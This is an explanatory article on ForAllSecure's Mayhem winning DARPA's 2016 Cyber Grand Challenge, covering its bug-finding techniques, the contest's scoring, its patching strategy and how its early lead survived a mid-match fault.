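# Thanassis Avgerinos and Mayhem's win at the 2016 DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge

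## What was the Cyber Grand Challenge, and what was Mayhem?

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking tournament played entirely by machines. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Mayhem, entered by the Pittsburgh start-up ForAllSecure, finished first of seven and won the company $2 million, although it had stopped submitting patches and attacks partway through the match.

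### Avgerinos and ForAllSecure

Thanassis Avgerinos had worked on Mayhem since it was a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. By his own account, he studied at the National Technical University of Athens and then spent five years at Carnegie Mellon as a researcher in electrical and computer engineering. His field was program analysis, which involves writing software that examines other software for mistakes. In 2010 he published an introduction to two of the field's main techniques with Edward Schwartz and David Brumley, the professor who led the group. Mayhem used both techniques.

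The name Mayhem dates from 2011, according to *The Story of Mayhem* (Mastilak, 2021). Avgerinos recalled that he and a fellow student, Alex Rebert, were naming their prototype and wanted "a name for a system that 'breaks' programs". They founded ForAllSecure with Brumley in 2012. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Avgerinos received his master's degree in 2013 and his doctorate in 2014, so he finished his thesis after the company was founded. Shortly before the final, he said in Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking* that the company's goal was to build a tool that would find security flaws on its own, "before the bad guys do", and then repair them.

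The contest team had eight members. DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the printed programme for the event, names Brumley, Avgerinos and Rebert as the team's leaders, and Rebert was captain. Avgerinos calls himself the author of Mayhem, which probably means one author among several. Rebert later received an award for the system and, in *Innovators Under 35*, shared the credit with Avgerinos, Brumley and five others by name.

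### The contest

DARPA launched the challenge in 2013 to test fully automated systems for cyber defence (*Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act*, 2013). Mike Walker, who ran the project, told reporters that intruders could use an unknown flaw for 312 days on average before anyone else discovered it, and that software vendors then needed a median of 24 days to issue a patch. He wanted machines to cut that whole span from a year "to minutes or seconds" (Pellerin, 2016). By July 2016 DARPA had spent $55 million on the challenge.

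The format came from capture the flag, a game that human hackers play at conferences. Each team runs a server with the same flawed programs, repairs its own copies and attacks the other teams' copies. In the contest, a machine that could do all this without help was called a cyber reasoning system.

DARPA (2015) counted 104 teams at registration. Two dry runs reduced the field, and 28 teams reached the qualifier in June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs they had not seen before; a human contest might set about 10 programs over 48 hours. For each program, a machine had to return a repaired version and an input that made the original crash. The machines did not attack each other at this stage. Together, the teams fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew about, but that total takes the best answer to each problem from any team. Walker said no single machine came close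 to it.

Seven teams qualified for the final, and DARPA gave each $750,000 to prepare. ForAllSecure was one of three finalists that DARPA had already been funding; the other four had funded themselves. Rebert told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that the timing suited the company well because the contest financed two years of research on its product.

The finalists programmed computers that DARPA had built, each with about 1,000 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had written for the contest. Tyler Nighswander, a ForAllSecure engineer, told Vamosi that this kept the teams on an equal footing because nobody's existing tools would work on DECREE straight away.

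The teams lost all contact with their machines the day before the match. On stage, an air gap surrounded the seven computers, with no network connection in or out. A robotic arm carried match data across the gap on Blu-ray discs. DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style* recounts that the agency also asked the electricians to leave every cable in plain view, so that spectators could see that nobody was helping the machines.

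Accounts disagree on how long the match lasted. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, an archive of the contest's data, gives the most exact figures, 96 rounds over 9 hours and 12 minutes. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) gives "almost 10 hours", while DARPA (2016), a day later, gives "more than eight". Vamosi gives 95 rounds, perhaps because the numbering ran from 0 to 95.

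### What a machine did in a round

A round consisted of 270 seconds of play and at least 30 seconds of scoring. Over the day, an automated referee introduced and retired 82 challenge programs on a fixed schedule, keeping each in play for at least 15 rounds. The programs were small network services written for the contest, each with at least one deliberate flaw. The organisers gave the competing machines only the compiled programs, which are the raw instructions a processor executes, and kept the source code, where a programmer would normally look for mistakes.

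A machine could answer mainly by submitting a patched replacement for its own copy of the service or an attack on a particular rival's copy. The referee launched the attacks itself and mixed them with as many as 1,050 ordinary test requests per program, so a defender could not assume that any given message was hostile. The machines could also filter their incoming traffic, but most teams avoided this for fear of slowing their services down, according to *House Rules* (2018), by Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring.

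When a machine submitted a patched program, every rival received a copy one round before it went live and could search it for flaws that the patch had missed or introduced. Rebert thought this raised the standard of play, because a team could not rely on its opponents not knowing what it had changed. Patching also took the service offline for a round, which hurt the team's score.

An attack counted only if it met the referee's standard of proof. In the qualifier any crash had been enough, but a crash by itself shows merely that something has gone wrong, and many crashes are of no use to an intruder. The final therefore accepted two kinds of proof of vulnerability:

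- **Controlled crash.** The attack had to make the program fail with two of the processor's registers holding values that the referee had named moments earlier. One of the two was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction to execute. Whoever can set it can steer the program, so this proof stood in for an intruder running code of their own on someone else's machine.
- **Memory disclosure.** The attack had to read four consecutive bytes out of a region that the referee had filled with secret data, which changed every time the program started. This stood in for theft of passwords or keys. Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that DARPA liked to cite as an example of slow human patching, was a leak of this sort.

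For the first kind of proof, LegitBS's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* specifies that the attacker had to match at least 20 bits in each register, so a blind guess had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. The second kind was slightly easier to guess. One team began submitting random guesses at the secret bytes, and Price and colleagues report that one guess was right.

### How Mayhem found flaws

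Four years before the final, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues described a prototype of Mayhem in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. The prototype searched compiled programs for exploitable flaws and produced a working exploit for every flaw it reported. Its core was symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as unknowns, like the *x* in an equation, and works out which inputs lead to which parts of the code.

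The alternative is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. Ned Williamson, another member of the contest team, compared fuzzing to guessing an answer very quickly and symbolic execution to solving for it. Suppose a program enters a block of code only when four bytes of its input match a particular value. A random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. A symbolic executor takes the condition from the program's instructions and passes it to a solver, which returns the right bytes at once.

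At each branch in the program, symbolic execution has to consider both outcomes. If *f* is the formula for reaching the branch and *e* is the condition tested there, the executor now has two formulas to follow, *f* ∧ *e* (the condition holds) and *f* ∧ ¬*e* (it does not). The number of paths doubles with each independent branch, so thirty in a row give more than a billion. The first of the two technical problems addressed in the 2012 paper was how to explore so many paths without running out of memory.

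Existing tools explored a program's paths in one of two ways. Some followed one path at a time, which used little memory but required restarting the program for every path, often repeating millions of instructions. Others copied the program's whole state at each branch and kept all the copies, which avoided the repetition but eventually filled the memory and slowed the tools to a halt. The prototype switched between the two methods. It began by copying states. When memory ran short, it set some paths aside, keeping the formula for each and discarding the bulky snapshot of the running program. To resume a path, it took one input that satisfied the saved formula and ran the program on it at close to normal speed until it reached the point where that path had been set aside. Cha and colleagues measured a speed-up of between 2 and 10 times over the one-path-at-a-time method.

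Their second problem was memory addresses that depend on the input, which are common in compiled code. For instance, a routine that converts text to lower case may use each character as an index into a table of 256 entries, so if the character is unknown, the location the program reads is unknown too. A tool can pick one possible address and continue, but it may then miss the path that leads to an exploit. If it instead treats all of memory as unknown, the formulas become too hard to solve.

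Mayhem took a middle course. When the program wrote to an uncertain address, the prototype chose a single address. When the program read from one, the prototype used the solver to find the lowest and highest possible addresses and put only that slice of memory into the formula. It then looked for regularities in the slice. The lower-case table, for example, reduces to three straight-line rules, because the routine adds 32 to the capital letters and leaves the characters on either side unchanged. If the slice was still too large, the prototype chose a single address. It could not have generated 40% of its exploits with the simpler approach of always choosing a single address.

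Whenever a jump in the program depended on the input, the prototype built another formula to check whether an attacker could take over the instruction pointer and run code. Any solution to that formula was a finished exploit. In tests on Linux and Windows software, it produced exploits for 29 flaws. Only two were previously undocumented, so the tests were stronger evidence that Mayhem could exploit flaws in real programs than that it could find new ones. A person still had to choose the program and specify which inputs an attacker might control. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a later run on 37,391 programs from the Debian version of Linux, which found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would have given an attacker a command prompt.

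The contest required more than this prototype could do. Nighswander said the team adapted the old system and wrote a lot of new code, because the old system existed mainly to support academic papers and the new one had to find as many exploitable bugs as possible. Separate components searched for bugs, turned them into attacks and repaired the programs. According to Williamson, in ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, the work took thousands of hours over two years, much of it on the symbolic executor.

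By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the final and symbolic execution found 33%. He had long regarded symbolic execution as the promising line of research, but he wrote that the contest taught the team that it was a mistake to look for a single best technique. The 2016 system ran several techniques side by side and fed the results of each into the others. One of them explored the area around any crash, on the theory that bugs cluster.

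That feedback is also why Brumley warned against taking the percentages at face value. They show only which technique made the final discovery. Often the symbolic executor had solved the conditions for reaching a promising stretch of code, then handed over to the fuzzer, which tried variations from there and hit the bug. The fuzzer was credited with a bug it might never have reached alone. Brumley does not say how many of the 67% were found this way, so the figures don't show how much each technique contributed.

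### The prizes

DARPA confirmed the first two places on the morning after the match. Third place took its verification team until 7 August.

| System | Team | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure, Pittsburgh | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and the University of Virginia) | $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, Santa Barbara | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | none |
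| Galactica | CodeJitsu (Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne) | none |
| Jima | CSDS (University of Idaho) | none |
| Crspy | disekt, Athens, Georgia | none |

ForAllSecure announced in *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* (2016) that it would spend the $2 million on continuing "to automatically check the world's software for exploitable bugs". Brumley told Carnegie Mellon University that he expected the money to help bring Mayhem to consumers in the near future, so that people could find out whether the software in a phone or a thermostat was safe before anyone attacked it.

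## Why did Mayhem leave some flawed programs unpatched?

Every challenge program in the final had at least one flaw, but a machine that replaced a program lost all of its points for that program for one round. Most of the flaws never led to a successful attack, so a machine that patched all of them repeatedly lost points for protection it did not need. ForAllSecure's engineers designed Mayhem to compare the points it would lose by applying each patch with the points it would likely lose without it.

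### The scoring rule

A machine earned a separate score for every program in every round, and its total was the sum of them all. Price and colleagues defined each score as a product of three terms, which the scoreboard multiplied by 100:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

They chose to multiply the terms so that no machine could win by excelling at one job and neglecting the others.

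The availability score ran from 0 to 1. The organisers needed it because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Each challenge program's author therefore supplied a generator that could produce thousands of test requests, along with the logic for checking the answers. The referee counted how many tests a replacement program passed, and measured how much extra processor time, memory and waiting time it needed and how much its file had grown. The worst result set the availability score. The first 5% of extra time or memory carried no penalty, a figure that Price and colleagues took from industry requirements for security products. File growth counted at a quarter of its size, so a file could grow by 20% without penalty.

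The security score was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine exploited on that program. *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a talk by Davidson of the team behind Xandra, gives the resulting range as 0 to 400 points. A machine that ran the original program and never attacked anyone earned 200 points in a round when no rival exploited the program and 100 when one did.

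Replacing a program set its availability to zero for one round. Since the three scoring terms were multiplied, the machine also lost any bonus for attacks on that program. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the makers of the third-placed machine, Mechanical Phish, reports that changing a network filter carried the same penalty.

In the qualifier, the organisers ran their own attacks against every submission, and a machine scored zero on a program unless it blocked at least one of them. Returning the original program therefore earned nothing, even with a working attack attached. A flawless patch earned 2 points, or 4 with a successful attack. The organisers dropped their own attacks for the final because they expected the machines to keep changing their programs, which would probably stop prewritten attacks from working after the first round. As a result, a machine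 lost points for a flaw in the final only if one of its six rivals exploited it.

### When a patch paid for itself

Suppose a program has *n* rounds left, and in each round there is a chance *p* that some rival exploits it. A machine that leaves the program alone earns an average of 200 − 100*p* points per round, or (200 − 100*p*)*n* in total, before any bonus for attacking. A machine that patches it earns nothing in the round of downtime and 200*A* in each later round, where *A* is the availability of the patched program, for a total of 200*A*(*n* − 1).

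A perfect patch (*A* = 1) gives the higher total only if *pn* > 2, where *pn* is the number of rounds in which the machine should expect a break-in if it does nothing. A round of downtime lost the machine 200 points and a round of successful attack lost it 100, so a patch was worth installing only if it prevented more than two exploited rounds.

For an imperfect patch, the condition is *p* > 2 − 2*A*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The table gives the chance of attack per round above which patching is worthwhile.

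| Rounds left | Perfect patch | Availability 0.95 | Availability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

With ten rounds left, a small loss of availability raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.29. A patch that halves availability can never raise the score, because even a program that rivals exploit in every round still earns 100 points. A steady attack bonus doesn't change these thresholds, because it raises the patched and unpatched totals in the same proportion.

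The calculation assumes that *p* stays constant, that the patch stops every attack and that the original program has an availability of 1. The last assumption is nearly true. Team Shellphish compared the machines' average scores in each program's first round, before any patch could take effect, and found values between 0.982 and 0.999. A constant *p* is less realistic, because a rival with a working attack could launch it again every round. The chance of a break-in might be close to zero for an hour and then close to one. Rebert told Vamosi that the ideal strategy would be to see one round ahead and patch only the programs that someone was about to exploit.

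A team could also lose more than 100 points in a round when its program was exploited. One team wrote attacks that captured the secret data and then trapped the victim's program in an endless loop, which used up processor time and could slow the victim's other services. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this changed anyone's score.

The teams could not do this arithmetic precisely before the match because they did not know how much a given slowdown would reduce *A*. DARPA kept the formula secret to stop teams from tailoring their machines to it. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) argued that this made little sense when nobody could adjust a machine once play had begun. Finalists could see real performance scores only in practice sessions, which started without warning and lasted about half an hour. Price and colleagues later accepted that the secrecy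 had caused some teams to model the penalty incorrectly.

### How Mayhem chose

According to Brumley, as soon as a new program arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, inputs used to check whether a changed program still behaves like the original. It then built several candidate replacements using two methods.

One method, hardening, added general protections whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw. Brumley compared these to seat belts. A typical example is the stack canary, a value stored beside the address to which a function will return. An attacker who overruns the memory next to that address usually overwrites the canary too, and the program stops when it detects the change. With the other method, Mayhem rewrote the part of the program that contained a known bug and inserted a safety check there.

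Mayhem replayed its tests on each candidate patch to measure the loss of speed and function, then picked the best one available at that point in the match. It could also field none of them. Brumley said a patch with 5% overhead might be too risky to use unless the team thought someone was attacking the program. Mayhem could estimate the worked example's *A* by testing its own patches, but it had to infer *p* from its opponents' behaviour.

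Rebert described two clues to *p*. If Mayhem found a bug within a couple of seconds of starting its analysis, other machines would probably find it too, so Mayhem patched it. The referee also reported when a machine's own copy of a program crashed. A crash meant a rival had probably found a bug, though it did not show whether the rival could exploit it.

ForAllSecure expected some opponents to patch a program after any crash. When Mayhem found an input that crashed a program but could not turn it into a working attack, it sent the input anyway, so that the victim might take its service offline for a needless patch. Nighswander said that Mayhem always sent something, even if it had no attack, because the extra traffic might confuse other teams. Under the rules, a machine could launch up to ten attacks per round against each rival's copy of a program, with no penalty for failed attacks.

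Neither Rebert nor Price and colleagues report how many needless patches the decoys caused. Mayhem could have been tricked the same way, since a few other teams also sent attacks they had no particular reason to expect to work.

Team Shellphish counted only 10 programs that Mayhem patched. The count is low partly because a fault kept Mayhem from submitting anything for much of the second half of the contest, so it makes Mayhem's patching strategy look more cautious than it was.

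### How many programs rivals exploited

Price and colleagues report that the machines exploited 20 of the 82 challenge programs, or 24%. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), a paper by some of Mechanical Phish's makers, gives 20 of 82 in its introduction but 20 of 87 in its background section. The organisers' total of 82 is almost certainly right, and GrammaTech, one of the partners behind Xandra, also gives 82 in its account, *The Cyber Grand Challenge*.

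Finding a flaw was often much easier than exploiting it. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced working attacks for only 15, partly because of errors in its own code. In the notes on one challenge program by Joe Rogers, for example, the flaw is rated easy to discover and fix but hard to exploit, because triggering it overwrote large parts of the program's working memory. An attacker had to rebuild that memory correctly before the program would do anything useful. Jima attacked the program in round 1 but failed against Mayhem and at least three other machines.

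Because so few attacks succeeded, Price and colleagues concluded that a machine would have scored more by patching a program only after a successful attack on it. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. Suppose a machine notices a break-in as soon as the round ends and submits a perfect patch in the next round. It loses 100 points in each of those two rounds and 200 in the round of downtime, a total of 400. Patching in advance loses 200 points whether or not an attack comes. Waiting therefore loses fewer points on average if rivals exploit fewer than half of the programs. At the final's rate of 24%, waiting would have lost about 98 points per program, roughly half the loss from patching everything in advance.

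Team Shellphish thought the best strategy in principle was to patch a program once it was exploited, but rejected this as impractical because exploitation was hard to detect. The reported crashes did not reliably indicate a successful attack, and the programs' complicated behavior made it difficult to find one by replaying recorded traffic.

### What the other teams did

Rebert recalled that one team "decided to patch everything" and that it did not work out well. He did not name the team, but Mechanical Phish fits the description. Its makers had been undecided between patching every program and patching only those they had built a working attack for. The second option rested on much the same reasoning as Mayhem's first clue, that if one machine could exploit a bug, the others probably could too. A few hours before the match, encouraged by how well their patches seemed to work, they chose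 to patch everything.

They had assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier. If that had been right, the choice would have been sensible, because on the calculation above, waiting would have lost about 280 points per program and patching in advance only 200. The mistake was to use crashes to predict successful attacks when the final required a much stricter proof.

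Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs. It later withdrew 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. Unlike Mayhem, it did not test its patches for speed and function during the match. Its team had decided against this because fewer than 2% of its patches had caused such problems in earlier trials. It lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone.

Team Shellphish then recalculated the match under other strategies. Mechanical Phish had scored 254,452. If it had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and finished second. If it had patched each program only after launching its own attack on it, it would have scored 271,506, 1,464 more than Mayhem's winning total. The never-patching simulation assumed that any attack that worked on one machine would also have worked on Mechanical Phish, then and in every later round. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues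 cautioned that every team could find a better strategy in hindsight, and that nobody had known beforehand how many programs would be exploited.

Price and colleagues describe three other approaches without naming the teams:

- Team A usually patched only after a sign that a rival had broken in. It then kept the patch even if the patched service had stopped working, because its engineers had removed the code for handling that case at the last minute.
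- Team B patched all but three programs, regardless of attacks, and went back to the original if a patch performed badly.
- Team C patched about half of its programs, also regardless of attacks, and usually responded to a bad patch by submitting another.

Team B may well be Mechanical Phish. Both machines returned to the original program after a bad patch, and both withdrew some good patches because an unrelated service had slowed everything else down. If they are the same machine, the two accounts are not independent evidence.

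Xandra had the best defence. Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018), in *Xandra*, report that it came first for security, second for availability and fourth for evaluation. It limited the overhead of its patches with Zipr, a tool that rewrites compiled programs. Most leading tools of this kind left a full copy of the old code inside the new file, which at least doubled its size. *Zipr* describes how the tool avoided this, so that Xandra could add general protections with little increase in file size or loss of speed.

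Padding in the challenge programs also helped teams that used general protections. The organisers had padded each small program with an unneeded document and a routine that checked it, so that a modest patch would not look like a large proportional increase. Several replacements used fewer resources than the originals because teams had removed this padding. This weakened a rule meant to favour precise repairs over general protections.

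Davidson compared all seven machines. The table's right-hand columns appear to show how many points each machine's defences gained or lost compared with running the original programs, though his slides do not define these columns.

| System | Security rank | Evaluation rank | Availability rank | Programs never exploited | Exploited programs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 6 | 6 | 1 | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
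| Xandra | 1 | 4 | 2 | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 2 | 1 | 5 | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 3 | 3 | 4 | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 4 | 2 | 6 | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 7 | 7 | 3 | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 5 | 5 | 7 | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

If that reading is correct, five of the seven machines would have done better with no defences at all. Xandra's patches saved the most points on programs that were attacked, but it lost nearly as many by patching programs that needed no protection. Mayhem lost only 477 points that way, equivalent to about two needless patches. It seems to have chosen the right programs from its clues, although it also had fewer chances to patch the wrong ones because it submitted nothing for much of the match.

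Some teams also used patches against their rivals. One team put a fake flaw in most of its replacement programs. The flaw was easy to find but could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. Other teams hid back doors in their replacements to punish any rival that copied them. Price and colleagues found no case in which a machine fielded one of these copies or exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident.

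### Security or the scoring rule?

One could object that a machine that knowingly leaves a flaw in place is pursuing points at the expense of security. DARPA wanted machines that could repair software, but in the final, leaving software unrepaired was often the better strategy. In *the only winning move*, an independent analysis of the score data, fuzyll (2016) raised the related problem that a machine lost nothing for missing a flaw unless a rival found it, even though the organisers knew where they had planted the flaws.

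The organisers replied that the penalty for patching copied a real constraint, since in practice downtime is "very costly and rarely tolerated". Companies do delay patches for this reason, and a patch that breaks a service can do more damage than a flaw nobody attacks. fuzyll also defended the design, arguing that the best scores required both a working patch and a working attack, which together showed that a machine had understood the flaw.

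This answer justifies penalizing downtime, but not the size of the penalty. In the contest, a team lost as many points for one round offline as for two rounds under successful attack. A company may suffer far more from the theft of its customer records than from a few minutes offline, and the harm continues after the patch. If teams had lost 1,000 points for each exploited round and everything else had stayed the same, a perfect patch with ten rounds left would have been worth deploying at any chance of attack above 0.02, a tenth of the contest's threshold.

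The value of a patch also depends on how long the program will stay in use. A challenge program might have only a few rounds left before the referee retired it, while ordinary software can run for years and face any number of attackers. As *n* grows, one round of downtime becomes trivial, and a perfect patch is worth installing even if attacks are rare. Mayhem's method of comparing the losses from patching and not patching would still apply outside the contest, but it would lead to patching far more often. Price and colleagues thought that running their own attacks in the final, as they had in the qualifier, might have given the teams more reason to defend their programs.

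## How did Mayhem win after it stopped playing?

Mayhem finished with 270,042 points, 8,006 ahead of Xandra. It built most of that lead in the first 30 of the 96 rounds, before a fault gradually stopped it from submitting patches and attacks. After that it earned points mainly for keeping the original programs running, and only one of the six machines still playing earned more.

### The early lead

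fuzyll used DARPA's published data to compile a table of what every machine scored in every round. Running totals and leads have to be calculated from the table by adding up its rows. By that calculation Rubeus, Raytheon's machine, was in front after round 6 with 17,548 points to Mayhem's 17,508. Mayhem overtook it in round 7 and led for the rest of the match. TechYes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale* puts the change of lead at round 10, but by the end of that round Mayhem was already 2,364 points clear.

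Patching caused one early dip in Mayhem's score. Lunge Technology's contest archive, *Scores as of this round*, shows that Mayhem replaced three programs in round 4 and that its score fell from 2,733 to 2,242, then recovered to 2,765 in round 5.

Mayhem scored more than 3,000 points in every round from 12 to 22. With 15 programs in play, 3,000 was the most a machine could earn without attacking anyone. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem captured 185 "flags" through successful attacks on 10 different programs in the first 49 rounds. Mechanical Phish captured more flags, 206, but from only 6 programs, and no other machine exploited more than 5.

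### The refused restart

The ForAllSecure team could watch the network traffic during the match but not the scores. Nighswander told Vamosi that before the public show began, the team noticed that Mayhem had sent nothing for a whole round. Mayhem normally sent traffic in every round, so they knew at once that something was wrong. It sent nothing in the next rounds either. The only other clues were the computer's temperature and power use, and the computer was still drawing a lot of power.

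The team asked DARPA to restart the machine, expecting it to reconnect by itself. The organisers paused the game for an audit, then refused. Mike Walker, the programme manager, explained that they could intervene only after a "hardware induced or framework induced failure", meaning a fault in DARPA's computers or in the contest software. They had found neither fault. Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game", and they had to let it because the contest required full autonomy. Team Shellphish recalled that the organisers had earlier turned down a proposal to allow debugging during the final.

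The audience did not know this yet. The evening show replayed the match from the start, with live interviews between the rounds, so Rebert had to talk about Mayhem's promising opening when he already knew the system had broken down. When the replay reached round 60, the presenters gave Mayhem's lead as 10,000 points, close to the 9,899 calculated from the table. Rebert also told the audience that a technical difficulty had stopped Mayhem from submitting patches and attacks.

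By then the team had assumed it had lost and had begun handing out its Mayhem T-shirts. As the replay went on, team members saw how quickly Mayhem had scored while it was working. They remembered that an idle machine still earned points and began estimating whether the lead could last. Nighswander described the mood as "cautiously optimistic".

The next day Mayhem's Twitter account joked that "it seems the only winning move is not to play", a line from the film *WarGames*. fuzyll began the analysis to test whether the joke was true.

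### Suspected causes

The team never established what went wrong. Nighswander said they had seen little reason to record detailed logs for a one-time match, so they had little to examine afterwards.

He suggested that a disk in Mayhem's main database computer may have failed, slowing the whole system. Match data would then have arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so its answers were ready only after the round was over. Nighswander thought officials had told the team that Mayhem was trying to update rounds that had already finished. For example, it might have sent its answers for round 58 during round 60, and the contest server would have rejected them. This would explain why the computer seemed busy but produced nothing usable.

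Williamson suspected a fault that appeared only after the system had been running for a certain time. He said the team had never done a practice run as long as the match. His explanation fits a growing backlog. A backlog that builds up in any long run is a design error rather than bad luck, as a failed disk would have been, and a full rehearsal might have exposed it.

Mechanical Phish had a similar problem in the same match. Every minute, one of its components tried to download all the recorded network traffic, including what it had already downloaded. The task soon took longer than its time limit, and the machine analysed no traffic after the first 15 rounds. It could still patch and attack because its makers had divided it into parts that could fail and restart separately. This makes a backlog in Mayhem more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

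### When did Mayhem stop?

The do-nothing baseline roughly measures how much Mayhem was still gaining from its own decisions. fuzyll assumed that an attack that worked on any machine's copy of a program would also have worked on the imaginary machine's copy in that round. The sums below use figures from fuzyll's table.

| Rounds | Mayhem | Do-nothing baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 17,508 | 17,600 | −92 |
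| 7–29 | 69,693 | 57,900 | +11,793 |
| 30–37 | 23,126 | 22,900 | +226 |
| 38–70 | 93,115 | 93,400 | −285 |
| 71–94 | 64,800 | 64,800 | 0 |
| 95 | 1,800 | 1,900 | −100 |

After round 37 Mayhem was 11,927 points above the baseline, and it did not beat the baseline in any later round. In *CGC Wrapup Video*, a post to a security mailing list, Nighswander (2017) said that Mayhem "started degrading around round 30", which is about when its advantage disappeared.

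A score near the baseline still doesn't prove that Mayhem had stopped. A working machine that found no attacks and deployed no patches would score the same, and in rounds 38 and 39 no machine exploited anything.

Mayhem was still submitting work in round 49. Lunge Technology records that Mayhem replaced a program that round, and Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last flag to the same round. That last attack probably earned nothing, because Mayhem seems to have taken its own copy of the program offline for patching in the same round that it exploited its rivals' copies, which would have cancelled the attack bonus. Successful attacks hit only one program that round, and Mayhem's score of 2,800 is exactly what 14 working programs and one offline program would earn.

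From round 71 to round 94, Mayhem's score matched the baseline exactly. Computerworld may have meant this stretch when it reported that Mayhem was out of action for most of the final 30 rounds, and fuzyll gives a similar figure. Team Shellphish says Mayhem was offline for most of the second half. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, says it crashed "more than halfway into the tournament". If the failure was gradual, these accounts may describe different stages of it.

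Some reports conflict with the data. TechYes reported that Mayhem scored zero in several later rounds, but the table shows no zero for any machine. Mayhem's lowest score was 1,800 in round 95, when only 11 programs were in play. Communications of the ACM mentions an "availability crisis mid-game", but Mayhem's programs kept running and earning points.

A decision not to patch would not explain why Mayhem stopped playing, because it would not have stopped Mayhem's usual decoy traffic. Mayhem did assess the risk of patching, and TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* speculates that it stopped on purpose because it found that risk too high.

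Mayhem partly recovered near the end. Nighswander recalled that one program stayed in play for so long that an answer about ten rounds late was still valid. Mayhem may have lost points by recovering. In round 95 it fell 100 points below the baseline, which is what a machine would lose by taking a program offline for patching when a rival was already exploiting that program.

### Why the lead held

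Rebert told Vamosi that being down was "a pretty good strategy". He said Mayhem won because it had built a large lead early on, and because the scoring rule then penalized an idle machine only lightly, as the other machines launched few successful attacks.

The table below, also calculated from fuzyll's figures, divides the match after round 37, the last round in which Mayhem beat the baseline.

| System | Rounds 0–37 | Rounds 38–95 | Final score |
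|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 110,327 | 159,715 | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 101,498 | 160,538 | 262,036 |
| Do-nothing baseline | 98,400 | 160,100 | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 101,477 | 152,975 | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 94,084 | 157,675 | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 90,963 | 156,571 | 247,534 |
| Jima | 89,445 | 156,992 | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 91,799 | 144,449 | 236,248 |

Both of Rebert's reasons hold up. Mayhem's early lead came from defence as well as attack. Each flag was worth at most about 33 points, so Mayhem's 185 early flags could have added no more than about 6,200 points, roughly half of its margin over the baseline. Much of the rest came from avoiding attacks. Rivals exploited Mayhem's programs 54 times in the first 49 rounds and the baseline's 151 times, counting each program at most once per round. This comparison slightly favours Mayhem, because the imaginary baseline machine also faced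 Mayhem's own attacks.

In the remaining rounds, rivals exploited Mayhem's programs 106 times, almost the same as the baseline's 108, so Mayhem had lost nearly all of its defensive advantage. But attacks had become rarer. Up to round 37, the chance that some machine would exploit a rival's copy of a program in play was about 25% per round. From round 38 it fell to about 14%, and an idle machine earned an average of 186 of the 200 points available to it for each program. Rebert was unsure why, and suggested that the programs had changed or that Mayhem's absence had reduced attacks. Its absence must explain part of the drop, since it had been exploiting more programs than any other machine.

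Xandra was 8,829 points behind Mayhem after round 37. To catch up, it had to outscore Mayhem by an average of 152 points a round over the last 58 rounds, but it averaged 14. Mayhem's lead grew for much of that time and reached 10,204 points after round 83. Xandra then gained about 183 points a round over the last 12 rounds. At that pace, it would have needed about 44 more rounds to draw level.

The other challengers had damaged their own chances. Rubeus scored only 4,786 points in rounds 26 to 29, when an idle machine would have earned 11,100. The cause was probably a patch that, according to Computerworld, used so much processor time that it slowed the other services on the same computer. Mechanical Phish was just 21 points behind Xandra after round 37. Two rounds later, one of its patches appeared to slow its other patched programs, so it withdrew all its patches and took the downtime for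 each. It earned 3,808 points in rounds 40 to 42, when an idle machine would have earned 8,700.

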